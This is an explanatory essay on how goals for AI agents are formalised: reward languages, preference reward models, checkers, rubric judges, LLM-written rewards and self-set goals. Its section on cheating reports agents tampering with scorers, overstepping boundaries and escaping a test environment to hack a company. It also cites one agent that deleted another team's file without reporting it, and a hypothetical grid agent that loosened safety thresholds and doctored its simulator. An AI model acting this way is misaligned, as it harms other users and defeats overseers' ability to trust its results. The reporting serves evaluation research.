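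The jumps in the first row come from the same sensitivity that makes "always" hard to learn. A robot that never leaves the Hall satisfies "always stay in the Hall" with probability 1, and one with a tiny chance of leaving at each step satisfies it with probability 0. Under a discounted reward, the two robots would score almost equally. The second row holds because, when all effects are certain, a deterministic policy satisfies a formula with probability 0 or 1. LTL therefore gives such policies only two ranks, so it can't rank deliveries of four, six and eight steps in that order.

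Subramani and colleagues also prove that five of the languages can each express something that none of the other four can. These are LTL, reward machines, average reward, functions of one expected return, and rewards with an extra term that depends on how randomly the agent chooses its actions. They conclude that none of the 17 languages is both the most expressive and easy to optimise, and advise designers to learn several. They prove the expressiveness results but only suspect that the most expressive languages are intractable. The suspicion seems reasonable, since those languages allow arbitrary functions of trajectories or policies that give a learner nothing to generalise from.

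Abel and Ho compare the expressiveness and practical advantages of 11 goal languages in a table. It lists Markov reward, average reward and temporal logic as suitable for dynamic programming, and strict priority as unsuitable. It rates PDDL-style goals as expressive as Markov reward. Temporal logic gets a higher rating, with additional credit for time and regular expressions, and so do scoring programs. The credit for regular expressions suits reward machines better than LTL, which can't require the robot to be at the Dock on every second step while leaving the steps in between free.

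The table describes average reward and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues prove that each can express some goals that Markov reward can't, but also that Markov reward can express some goals that average reward can't and some that temporal logic can't, so neither is strictly more expressive. A designer who replaces the courier's discounted reward with an LTL formula can require the courier to stay upright for ever, but can no longer rank fast, medium and slow deliveries in that order.

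## Goals given by comparisons, automatic checks and written instructions

A person who asks a language model for a clear summary doesn't supply a reward function or a temporal formula, so developers need another way to turn the request into a goal they can train a model on. They can ask people to compare answers, write a program that checks answers, give a judge model a list of criteria, or have a model translate the instruction into a formal goal. These methods don't require anyone to write a reward by hand, but the resulting goal can still differ from what the person wanted.

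### Reward models

In the comparison method, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each answer a score r, to predict the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, each is predicted to win half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A is predicted to win 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A related method, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

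*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the formula from a simple model of a person who has a fixed value for each answer but judges it with random error. However, reward models usually learn from the pooled choices of many people with different values, and these need not fit the formula even if each person's choices do.

Pooling can also produce a ranking in which an answer doesn't get the highest score even though it beats each rival more than half the time. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 per cent of the time, and B beats C 90 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues cite a result that the fitted scores rank answers by their average share of wins. If people compare every pair equally often, A averages 51 per cent and B averages 69.5 per cent, so the reward model gives B the highest score.

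### A cycle that no scores can fit

Sometimes no scores match the votes at all. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, odds of two to one require a lead of log 2, or about 0.69. The scores would therefore have to satisfy

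r(A) − r(B) = r(B) − r(C) = r(C) − r(A) = 0.69.

The three differences between scores must add up to 0, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The required differences add up to 2.08, so no set of scores can meet all three requirements. The group's preferences are not transitive, although a scalar reward can represent each voter's own ranking.

The best-fitting scores are all equal, so they predict an even split for every pair. A reward model that instead ranks the answers, say A above B above C, matches two-thirds of the votes on two pairs and one-third on the other, for an accuracy of 56 per cent. A predictor that treats each pair separately can reach 67 per cent. A reward model's low accuracy can therefore come from disagreement among the voters as well as from poor training.

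### What a richer representation changes

A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding, and calculates the score from that list, so two answers with the same representation get the same score. Dong and colleagues use this fact to split into parts a reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts votes than a predictor that knows the true vote shares.

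Let p be the true share of votes for one answer over another, and q the share that the reward model predicts. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same in the representation. Write D(p‖q) for the average extra loss from predicting q when the true share is p. Then, averaged over all comparisons,

excess loss = D(p‖p̃) + D(p̃‖q).

The first term, which Dong and colleagues call the embedding loss, measures the information lost when the representation merges answers that people distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the scores fit the vote shares that remain visible after this merging.

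If the representation cannot distinguish A from C in the cycle above, it treats them as one option. B wins two-thirds of the votes against C and one-third against A, so B appears to tie with that option, and equal scores perfectly fit the votes as represented.

| Representation | Embedding loss | Lowest agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges A and C | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Distinguishes all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

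The coarser representation hides the cycle but predicts the votes no better.

Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost, the two terms that move in opposite directions as the representation becomes richer. They also measured both terms on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers. As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. They conclude that the best size depends on the data.

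However, if a richer representation keeps every distinction that the coarser one made, the lowest possible total error cannot increase, because the reward model could ignore the new distinctions. If total error is lowest at an intermediate level of detail, there must be another cause, such as imperfect fitting or a limit on which scores the model may use. The decomposition explains why some error remains however good the representation is, but it is a weak reason to prefer a coarse one.

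### Programs that check answers

For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly. Unit tests run a piece of software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, much as VAL verifies each action in a plan.

A proof checker can give a stronger guarantee than unit tests. Suppose a program should return the number of moves between any two rooms in the courier's building, and there are three tests: one move from Dock to Hall, one from Hall to Office, and two from Dock to Office. A program that only stores these three answers passes every test but may fail on a return trip, such as from Office to Dock. A formal specification could require the right answer for every pair of rooms, and a proof could show that the program meets it.

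Proof checkers can also handle arguments too long for people to read. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A computer can check either version. People still have to check that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less reading than checking the proof.

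Automatic checks make it practical to test a model many times. If a model succeeds on half its attempts, 100 attempts give its success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 10,000 attempts reduce this to 0.5. Laboratories can also compare their scores on the same tasks, as in the planning competitions. Developers can train a model on the checker's result, which works like the courier's reward for delivery. Luo and colleagues describe a broad shift in reinforcement learning environments from dense, hand-written rewards to sparse and preference-based ones.

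### Rubrics and judge models

No simple program can check whether a summary is clear and faithful. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and use a judge model to assess which criteria an answer meets. For a summary of a medical trial, the rubric might give 4 points for stating the main result, 2 for giving the number of patients and 4 for including nothing invented. A summary that leaves out only the number of patients scores 8, and one whose only fault is an invented side effect scores 6.

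A rubric is easier to inspect and change than a reward model, because the developer can see which criteria an answer lost points on. But the points also fix how much each criterion matters relative to the others. Under this rubric, a summary that invents a side effect scores 6 points, while an accurate one that omits the main result and the number of patients scores 4. A developer who would never accept an invented claim should give a score of 0 to any summary that contains one.

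The judge can also make mistakes, and training tends to exploit them. Suppose each bad answer has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. If a model tries 50, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one passes. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like those that passed more common. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore overstates its accuracy on answers from a model trained to satisfy it, and the same is true of a reward model.

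### From instructions to reward code and formulas

*R2E* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions for simulated robots. The model, Qwen3-Max, gets a description of the task and the environment's code. In each round it writes 16 candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each one and measures how well the policy performs the task. The system keeps the five best rewards found so far. After the first round, it asks the model for new ideas, more stable versions of the best reward, and combinations of two good ones.

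Chang and colleagues compare the results on a scale where an agent rewarded only for success scores 0 and an agent trained on a reward written by experts scores 1. Over six tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka, an earlier system, averaged 1.46. These averages are high largely because of one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet and R2E's score works out at 8.1. Over the other five tasks, R2E averaged 1.36 and Eureka 1.13, so both still did better than the experts' rewards, but by less.

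These scores measure how well the rewards help an agent learn, not how accurately the language model translated the instruction, because the system selects rewards using a measure of success that people had already written, such as forward speed for a walking robot. The goal is therefore already formal, and the language model supplies intermediate rewards that guide the agent toward it.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write reward code from expert demonstrations, without an instruction or a measure of success. The code should score the expert's states higher than those from random behaviour. The system shows the model the states that the code scores wrongly, and the model revises the code. An agent then trains on the best version, and its attempts become new examples of what not to reward.

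The last step can expose errors that the demonstrations don't reveal. Suppose every demonstration for the courier ends with the robot and the parcel in the Office. Reward code that checks only the robot's location would fit them all. But an agent trained on this reward would go straight to the Office without the parcel, which would give the language model an example of the error.

On four simulated walking and running tasks, agents trained on reward code written by GPT-4o earned 77 to 97 per cent of the return of agents trained on the true reward. Recovering each task's reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model. Sapora and colleagues point out that people can read and verify the resulting code, which they can't easily do with a neural network.

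A language model can also translate an instruction into PDDL or temporal logic, but a valid formula may still have the wrong meaning. For "deliver the parcel and come back to the Dock", a model might write

F delivered and F dock.

The courier starts at the Dock, so "F dock" is already true at the first step, and the courier can satisfy the whole formula by delivering the parcel and staying in the Office. The correct version is F (delivered and F dock). A plan validator can't catch this mistake, because it checks the plan against the formula, not against the original instruction. The user might catch it if the developer describes a run that satisfies one formula but not the other and asks whether it counts as success.

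### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

The advantages of automatic checking also influence which tasks researchers measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that most evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI systems have improved rapidly on these tasks, but they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. In the first results from their evaluation project, CRUX, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

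Such a gap is likely for two reasons. First, to make a research task checkable, an evaluator usually has to fix the question and the measure of success in advance, for example by asking for a lower error rate on a given data set. This removes the work of finding a question worth asking. Second, training on checkers' verdicts improves models most directly on tasks that have checkers.

The reviewers' verdict is evidence that agents could not yet do this kind of research, but it doesn't show that the gap is growing. Showing that would require repeatedly measuring performance on both kinds of task on a common scale, such as how long each task takes a skilled person, because a percentage of tests passed is hard to compare with a rejected paper. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models, which could at least show how quickly open-ended performance is changing.

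### Passing the check by cheating

A model can also get a high score on a verifiable task without doing what the task's author wanted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

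The rates for six models range from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
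| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model, though the rates could be higher or lower on other tasks.

The file-deletion task omits the condition that the agent must delete only files nobody is using. Formal languages can easily express this condition, so the designer could complete the goal by adding it. In the voting cycle, no choice of scores would work, so the designer has to use something other than a single score or decide whose preferences should count. A designer can distinguish these problems by asking whether any formula or reward in the same language would handle the failed case correctly.

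Tampering with the scorer is harder to fix by rewriting the goal. Sutton and Barto treat the calculation of reward as part of the environment, outside the agent's control, and that assumption fails when an agent can edit its own tests. The simplest remedy is to keep the tests where the agent can't change them, but this assumes that the agent stays inside the test environment. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

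Cheating also makes scores less informative, because a model that exploits a flaw in a difficult task may appear to have an ability it lacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### How much a safe reward must specify

A designer can correct a reward after each failure, but a very capable agent may cause failures that nobody anticipated. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this problem for consequentialist rewards, meaning rewards that depend only on outcomes. Its theorems don't cover rewards based directly on actions, such as a reward for closely imitating a person's actions.

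One example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks, but couldn't list every other trick in advance.

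Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent with an untrained policy knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by it would probably fall over, which is useless but fairly harmless. An agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange everything to suit that reward. V₀ is the best expected value, by the designer's standards, that a policy chosen in ignorance can achieve, and V̄ is the best that an arbitrary reward can achieve. They assume that V̄ is much lower than V₀ and call a result catastrophic if its value is below some threshold V† between the two.

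Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that a reward must contain for a capable agent to stay above the threshold. In bits, this is at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the value under the best arbitrary reward, and D is the same measure of extra loss as before, but in bits. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

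The factor 1/p appears because the designer has to rank outcomes before anyone knows which of them are attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent will go about a million places down the ranking before it finds one. The designer therefore has to put safe outcomes in roughly the first million places.

The theorem makes several strong assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its reward.
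- The designer fixes the reward in advance.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.
- The designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable.

The bound can also be small. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs take up. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem concerns the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. Picking one out would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

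The assumption that learning one outcome's value reveals nothing about the others is also unrealistic, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. In a second theorem, they group outcomes that have the same value, so that learning the value of one member reveals the value of the rest. They argue that p could still be tiny because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable agent may nearly always be able to reach some outcome in a broad group, such as all the outcomes in which the power stays on and nobody gets hurt. Then 1/p is close to 1 and the bound is much weaker.

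Even where the bound is large, the goal is expressible in this model, because some reward function matches the designer's preferences exactly. But that function may be too long to write down.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor reward can be useful if the agent is limited in how far it may depart from its starting policy. However little information the designer provides, there is usually some reward and some limit that together achieve more than V₀. Developers already apply such limits when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. However, a limited agent may also miss the best outcomes.

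Another response is to stop specifying the reward in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could give feedback while the agent works, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems don't cover this case, and they leave open the question of when such feedback would prevent a catastrophe. Ongoing feedback would also suit users whose goals change during a conversation.

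## Goals that an agent sets or revises for itself

In every example so far, someone other than the agent supplied the goal. But people choose many of their own goals, revise them and abandon some. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that such behaviour is hard to explain as maximising an external reward.

Whether a formal language can express a goal does not depend on who set it. If the courier robot itself decides to take the parcel to the Office, one line of PDDL can still express that goal. If self-set goals cannot be formalised, the reason must be how the agent comes to have them.

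### Agents that generate their own goals

Researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it generates and pursues its own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal for such an agent as a pair

g = (z, R),

where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures whether, or how far, the agent has achieved it. For the courier, z might be the words "parcel in the Hall", and R might return 1 when the parcel is there and 0 otherwise. The agent then repeats a loop:

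1. It observes the starting state.
2. A generator determines which descriptions count as available goals, and a selector picks one.
3. The agent acts, using a policy that takes the goal's description as an input.
4. It stores the attempt, relabels some of it with other goals, and uses each goal's success test to compute rewards.
5. A learner improves the policy. In more advanced agents, it also updates the descriptions, the success tests, the generator and the selector.

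Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic even if it only selects its goals. Of the 27 agents they classify, 12 rely on designers for both the goal descriptions and the tests of success. Nine learn only the descriptions, and six learn both. Even these six mostly work within a space that the designer fixed, such as camera images or positions in a maze.

One of the six, IMAGINE, creates new goals by recombining words from goals it has already encountered. An agent that knows "move the parcel", "move the box" and "lift the parcel" could propose "lift the box", but not "apologise to the owner", because the goals it knows don't contain "apologise" or "owner".

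### Learning progress

A selector that picks goals at random wastes much of its time on goals that are trivial or impossible. A common alternative is to practise the goals on which the agent's success rate is changing fastest. If C(g) is the success rate for goal g, the learning progress is

|C(g) now − C(g) earlier|.

The rule ignores the sign because a falling success rate means that the agent is forgetting something, and more practice may help. Suppose the courier picks goals in proportion to learning progress four times out of five, and otherwise picks at random so that it can notice progress on neglected goals:

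| Goal | Success earlier | Success now | Learning progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the Hall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 3% |
| Pick up the parcel | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Deliver the parcel | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 43% |
| Deliver and return | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 13% |
| Guess a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 3% |
| Enter a sealed room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% |

A rule that favoured goals of medium difficulty would rank the delivery and the coin toss equally, since the courier succeeds at each half the time. A rule based on learning progress would favour the delivery, because practice improves the courier's success rate only there.

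In practice the agent has to estimate its success rates. If it uses 20 attempts for each estimate, the estimated rate for the coin toss changes by about 0.13 on average through chance alone, which is more than the real progress on "deliver and return". With thousands of goals, the agent can't try each one often enough to average out this noise.

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) train a language model to predict the agent's success rate from the wording of a goal, so that practice on one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones. Their agent practised in a text-based world where it could pick up objects, grow plants, and use the plants to grow animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. Choosing goals at random would have led to about 500 attempts at the carnivore goals out of 500,000.

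With MAGELLAN, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category of possible goal. No other method did so unless experts had first sorted the goals into groups. A method that used such groups learned faster than MAGELLAN because it could set aside all impossible goals at once.

Gaven and colleagues cite four experiments from 2021 to 2024 as confirmation that people also monitor their learning progress when they choose what to practise. In the earliest, Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose freely among four activities, one of which was impossible to learn. The statistical models that best predicted their choices included learning progress as well as success rate. This is good evidence that progress influences what people choose to practise, but weaker evidence about how they come up with goals, because the experimenters supplied the activities.

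### Language models that propose their own tasks

A language model can write a task for itself and then try to solve it. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model does both. It proposes small programs and inputs, and Python runs them to get the outputs. The model then has to work out a missing program, input or output from the rest. If it solves a proposed task in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this as a common way to reward difficulty.

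The formula seems to favour tasks that are barely possible, but the model will usually fail such a task on every attempt, and the proposal then earns nothing. If the true chance of success is p and the model makes eight attempts, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The average reward is highest, at 0.65, for a task that the model solves about 26% of the time. It is 0.50 for a task solved half the time and 0.07 for one solved once in a hundred attempts. Unlike learning progress, this reward depends only on a task's current difficulty, so it doesn't indicate whether practice will help.

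These tasks were all about code, but training on them raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points and that of a version specialised in code by 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues used no tasks written by people, but both models had already been through ordinary pretraining.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that received no reward for proposing goals. Thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned task. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. The island reset every hour, but each agent kept its notes. The agents set themselves goals such as climbing the highest point or putting a block on top of each of the eleven hills within an hour.

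Cloos and colleagues then assigned each agent four goals, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 agents new to the island. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

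The skill depended on the notes. When the researchers erased everything one agent had written about a way to make new blocks, its average fell from six towers to two. Incorrect notes could also lower performance. Another agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased that note.

### Forming, suspending and dropping goals

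An agent may also need to change its goals in the middle of a plan, for reasons unrelated to learning. Planning researchers study this under the name goal reasoning. In 2010, Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described a loop called goal-driven autonomy, in which the agent compares what it observes with what its plan predicted, looks for an explanation of any difference, forms a goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue now. For the courier, this could work as follows:

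| Observation | Change in the courier's goals |
|---|---|
| The robot tries to enter the Office but is still in the Hall, so the door is probably locked | It forms the goal of getting the door open |
| Nobody answers its request for a key | It suspends the delivery but keeps a record of it |
| Its battery is low | It selects charging as its current goal |
| Someone opens the door | It resumes the delivery |
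| The owner collects the parcel in person | It drops the delivery |

In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed a rule for when an agent should drop a goal. An agent should keep a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for the goal no longer holds. Without a rule like this, an agent might abandon a plan at the first setback or continue with it when there is no longer any point.

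A designer can formalise all of this by writing each rule as a condition on what the agent believes and storing the status of each goal in the state. If the designer knows in advance when the agent should drop a goal, one fixed goal can replace the changing ones. For example, a courier that should deliver the parcel unless the owner collects it has the single temporal goal F (delivered or collected).

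### A reward for choosing goals

The same strategy might work for self-set goals in general. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level reward can score the policy that picks the goals. The current goal becomes part of the state and picking a goal becomes an action, so the higher-level reward is an ordinary reward in a larger decision process. If that reward depends on learning progress, the state must also record what the agent has learned. Such a reward can explain why the courier practises deliveries one week and something else the next, so a reward function can still describe an agent that chooses its own goals.

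However, it leaves the space of possible goals fixed. The model in *Absolute Zero* can invent any number of programs, but it can build only three kinds of task from them, all of which Python can check. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) discards any proposed task whose completion it can't verify, and gives no reward for proposing it. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) uses a similar filter to select tasks for training. An agent trained in these ways might set itself harder and harder puzzles, but it would never learn to set itself the goal of writing a moving story.

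*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) accepts that an agent's implementation or system prompt always constrains the goals it sets for itself. People can only set goals they can conceive of, but they can learn unfamiliar kinds of goals from other people. If an agent's goals must be checkable in Python, it can't adopt a goal such as writing a moving story, because Python will never be able to check whether a story is moving.

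The standard for choosing among goals is also fixed, and it may be the wrong one. An agent that chooses goals by learning progress stops choosing a goal once it has mastered it, as the courier does with entering the Hall. A pianist, by contrast, may keep playing a sonata for years after mastering it. The designer could add a reward for playing the sonata, but then the designer would have chosen the goal instead of the agent.

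Some designers instead ask a language model which goals are interesting, assuming it has absorbed human standards from its training text. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 175 people and five language models. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to brew and guessed its ingredients in order. Players earned nothing extra for learning recipes and didn't know a test would follow.

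People gradually explored the potions and learned to brew them, and their approaches varied. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and each model behaved similarly across runs. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a student would, helped only a little. Newer models may choose differently. The agents on the island developed a wide range of activities, but their world was richer and they were instructed to be curious.

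Those agents had no written standard for choosing goals, but their training and instructions gave them tendencies. A designer could let an agent revise its standard, but the agent would need another standard to judge the revision. As Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon point out, preferences about preferences lead to an infinite regress. This is a serious problem for a theory of where all goals come from, but less serious for formalisation, because a designer can stop the regress by fixing the highest standard, and people presumably also start from drives they never chose.

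### States that depend on the goal

A reward function normally assigns rewards to states and actions that the designer has already defined. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, instead start from the goal and derive the states from it. A hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, and the same person, when cold, may sort them by whether they give heat.

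Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a preference over lotteries of histories. Two lotteries belong to the same state if the goal ranks them equally:

S(g) = Δ(H) / ~g,

where Δ(H) is the set of all lotteries over histories, ~g means "equally good under goal g", and the slash means sorting the lotteries into groups of equals. They call these groups telic states.

The 2025 paper illustrates the idea with six routes from home to a park. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If that person also wants a coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't. A reward defined over the first set of states can't give these two kinds of route different values, so it can't express the second goal. The same problem arose in the two-button task when the state left out the last button pressed. An agent that keeps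 adopting new goals will often face this problem, since nobody can know in advance which distinctions those goals will require.

But distinctions that suffice to judge an outcome may be too coarse for choosing an action. A courier robot at the Dock without the parcel and one in the Hall with it have both delivered nothing so far. If the goal counts only deliveries, their histories are equally good, yet the first robot should pick up the parcel and the second should move right. The 2025 paper acknowledges that telic states need not be Markov, so the agent may also need a finer description of its situation.

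Amir, Niv and Langdon applied their account to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water, one of which gave more or gave it sooner. They modelled each rat's goal as a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts, short minus long delays, and right minus left choices. They required the squares of the weights to add to 1 and found the weights that gave the rat's history the highest score. These weights are proportional to the differences. A rat with average differences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0 per trial gets weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.

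The weights for amount and delay were larger for the real rats than for simulated rats that chose at random, which suggests that the real rats wanted more sugar water and wanted it sooner. But the method can't distinguish what a rat wants from what it gets, and the researchers chose the three differences themselves.

A Markov reward can still represent any self-set goal that satisfies Bowling and colleagues' five axioms, so the account doesn't rule out expressing such goals as rewards. Amir, Niv and Langdon take the possible actions and observations as given, although they suspect that goals shape these too. The 2025 paper describes the framework as a complement to reward-based learning.

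Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, use the link between goals and states to help an agent choose its goals. They judge a goal by whether the agent can reach every telic state through a series of small changes to its policy. In their example, an agent moves at random along a line, and its goal is to end in one region and avoid another. When they move the desired region farther away, reaching it requires too large a policy change, so their algorithm adds an intermediate region to the goal.

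The 2025 paper suggests that this could stop the regress, because being able to reach its states is useful to an agent whatever its goal. But an agent that is indifferent to everything has only one telic state and is always in it, so it passes the test perfectly. The test can therefore help an agent refine a goal it already has, but doesn't provide a reason to have that goal.

### Hidden, nested and changing human goals

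People often can't supply the preferences that these methods start from. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026) draw on earlier research to argue that people's goals are partly hidden from them, nested within broader goals, and liable to change. They cite a 2008 study in which people listed their objectives for a decision and often left out some that they later recognised as important. These people may have had a complete ranking of the outcomes but been unable to state it. If so, a designer could uncover more of it by asking them to compare examples, though the questions might also create new preferences.

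The nesting of goals matters because a broader goal affects what counts as success at a narrower one. Someone who asks for a summary of a report may be preparing for a meeting or drafting a proposal, and each purpose needs a different summary. Molinaro and colleagues propose storing goals in a network where "why" links lead to broader goals and "how" links lead to the steps towards them. One activity can serve several goals, so the network need not be a tree.

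They also want the network to record each change to a goal and whether a person or an AI system proposed it. If a goal changes according to a known rule, a fixed reward can include that rule, as with the parcel that the owner might collect. But when people discover what they want by doing the work, nobody can write such a rule in advance, so the system has to keep asking them what they want.

Who proposes a goal may affect whether anyone pursues it. Molinaro and colleagues report an experiment by Vivienne Chi and colleagues (2026) in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI system had written for them. The AI system's goals were equally relevant and better formulated, but people felt less ownership of them. The experiment doesn't show whether people would also be less likely to act on goals from a friend or a manager.

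Two goals with the same description and the same success test can therefore have different effects on what a person does, depending on who set them. Colas and colleagues define a goal by its description and success test alone, which leaves out who set it. A designer could add this information, so formal languages can express it. But the difference in effect is a reason not to replace people's own goals with better-written ones.

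### Pursuing a value one does not yet grasp

People with hidden goals already care about something they haven't put into words. The philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) discusses people trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet see what is good about the music as a music lover can, or there would be little need for the class. The student already understands wanting a good grade, but a student with no other reason could stop listening after the exam.

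Callard argues that such students act on what she calls proleptic reasons. They have some sense of the music's value, recognise that this sense is inadequate, and expect to gain a better one. This differs from ordinary ambition, in which people pursue something whose value they think they already understand.

Callard also describes a dilemma about how people can change their own values. If the new value follows from values a person already has, it isn't really new. If it doesn't, the person seems to have no reason to acquire it.

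A higher-level reward for choosing goals poses much the same dilemma. If it gives the right score to appreciating music, it contains the standard that the student is taking the class to acquire. If it rewards something else, such as learning progress, the student should give up music for juggling as soon as juggling brings faster progress. Callard answers that the student's early reasons depend on the value as the later, more appreciative self will understand it. The student doesn't yet have that understanding when signing up, and so can't use it to write a reward.

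Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon discuss a related problem, how to choose whether to undergo an experience that will change one's preferences, such as becoming a parent. They suggest that people could judge the choice by which states they could distinguish afterward. For example, a music student can reasonably expect to learn to hear differences they now miss. But learning to tell brands of printer paper apart would also add distinctions, and the suggestion doesn't explain why music is the better choice.

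Even so, someone else may be able to formalise the student's goal. A teacher who already appreciates the music could rank performances or write a test of what an attentive listener should notice, and the student could adopt that standard temporarily. An artificial agent could borrow a standard in the same way. But the student may come to love music that the teacher dislikes, and would then be right to abandon the teacher's test. In that case, neither of them had a correct ranking when the class began.

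## Creative goals and goals invented in play

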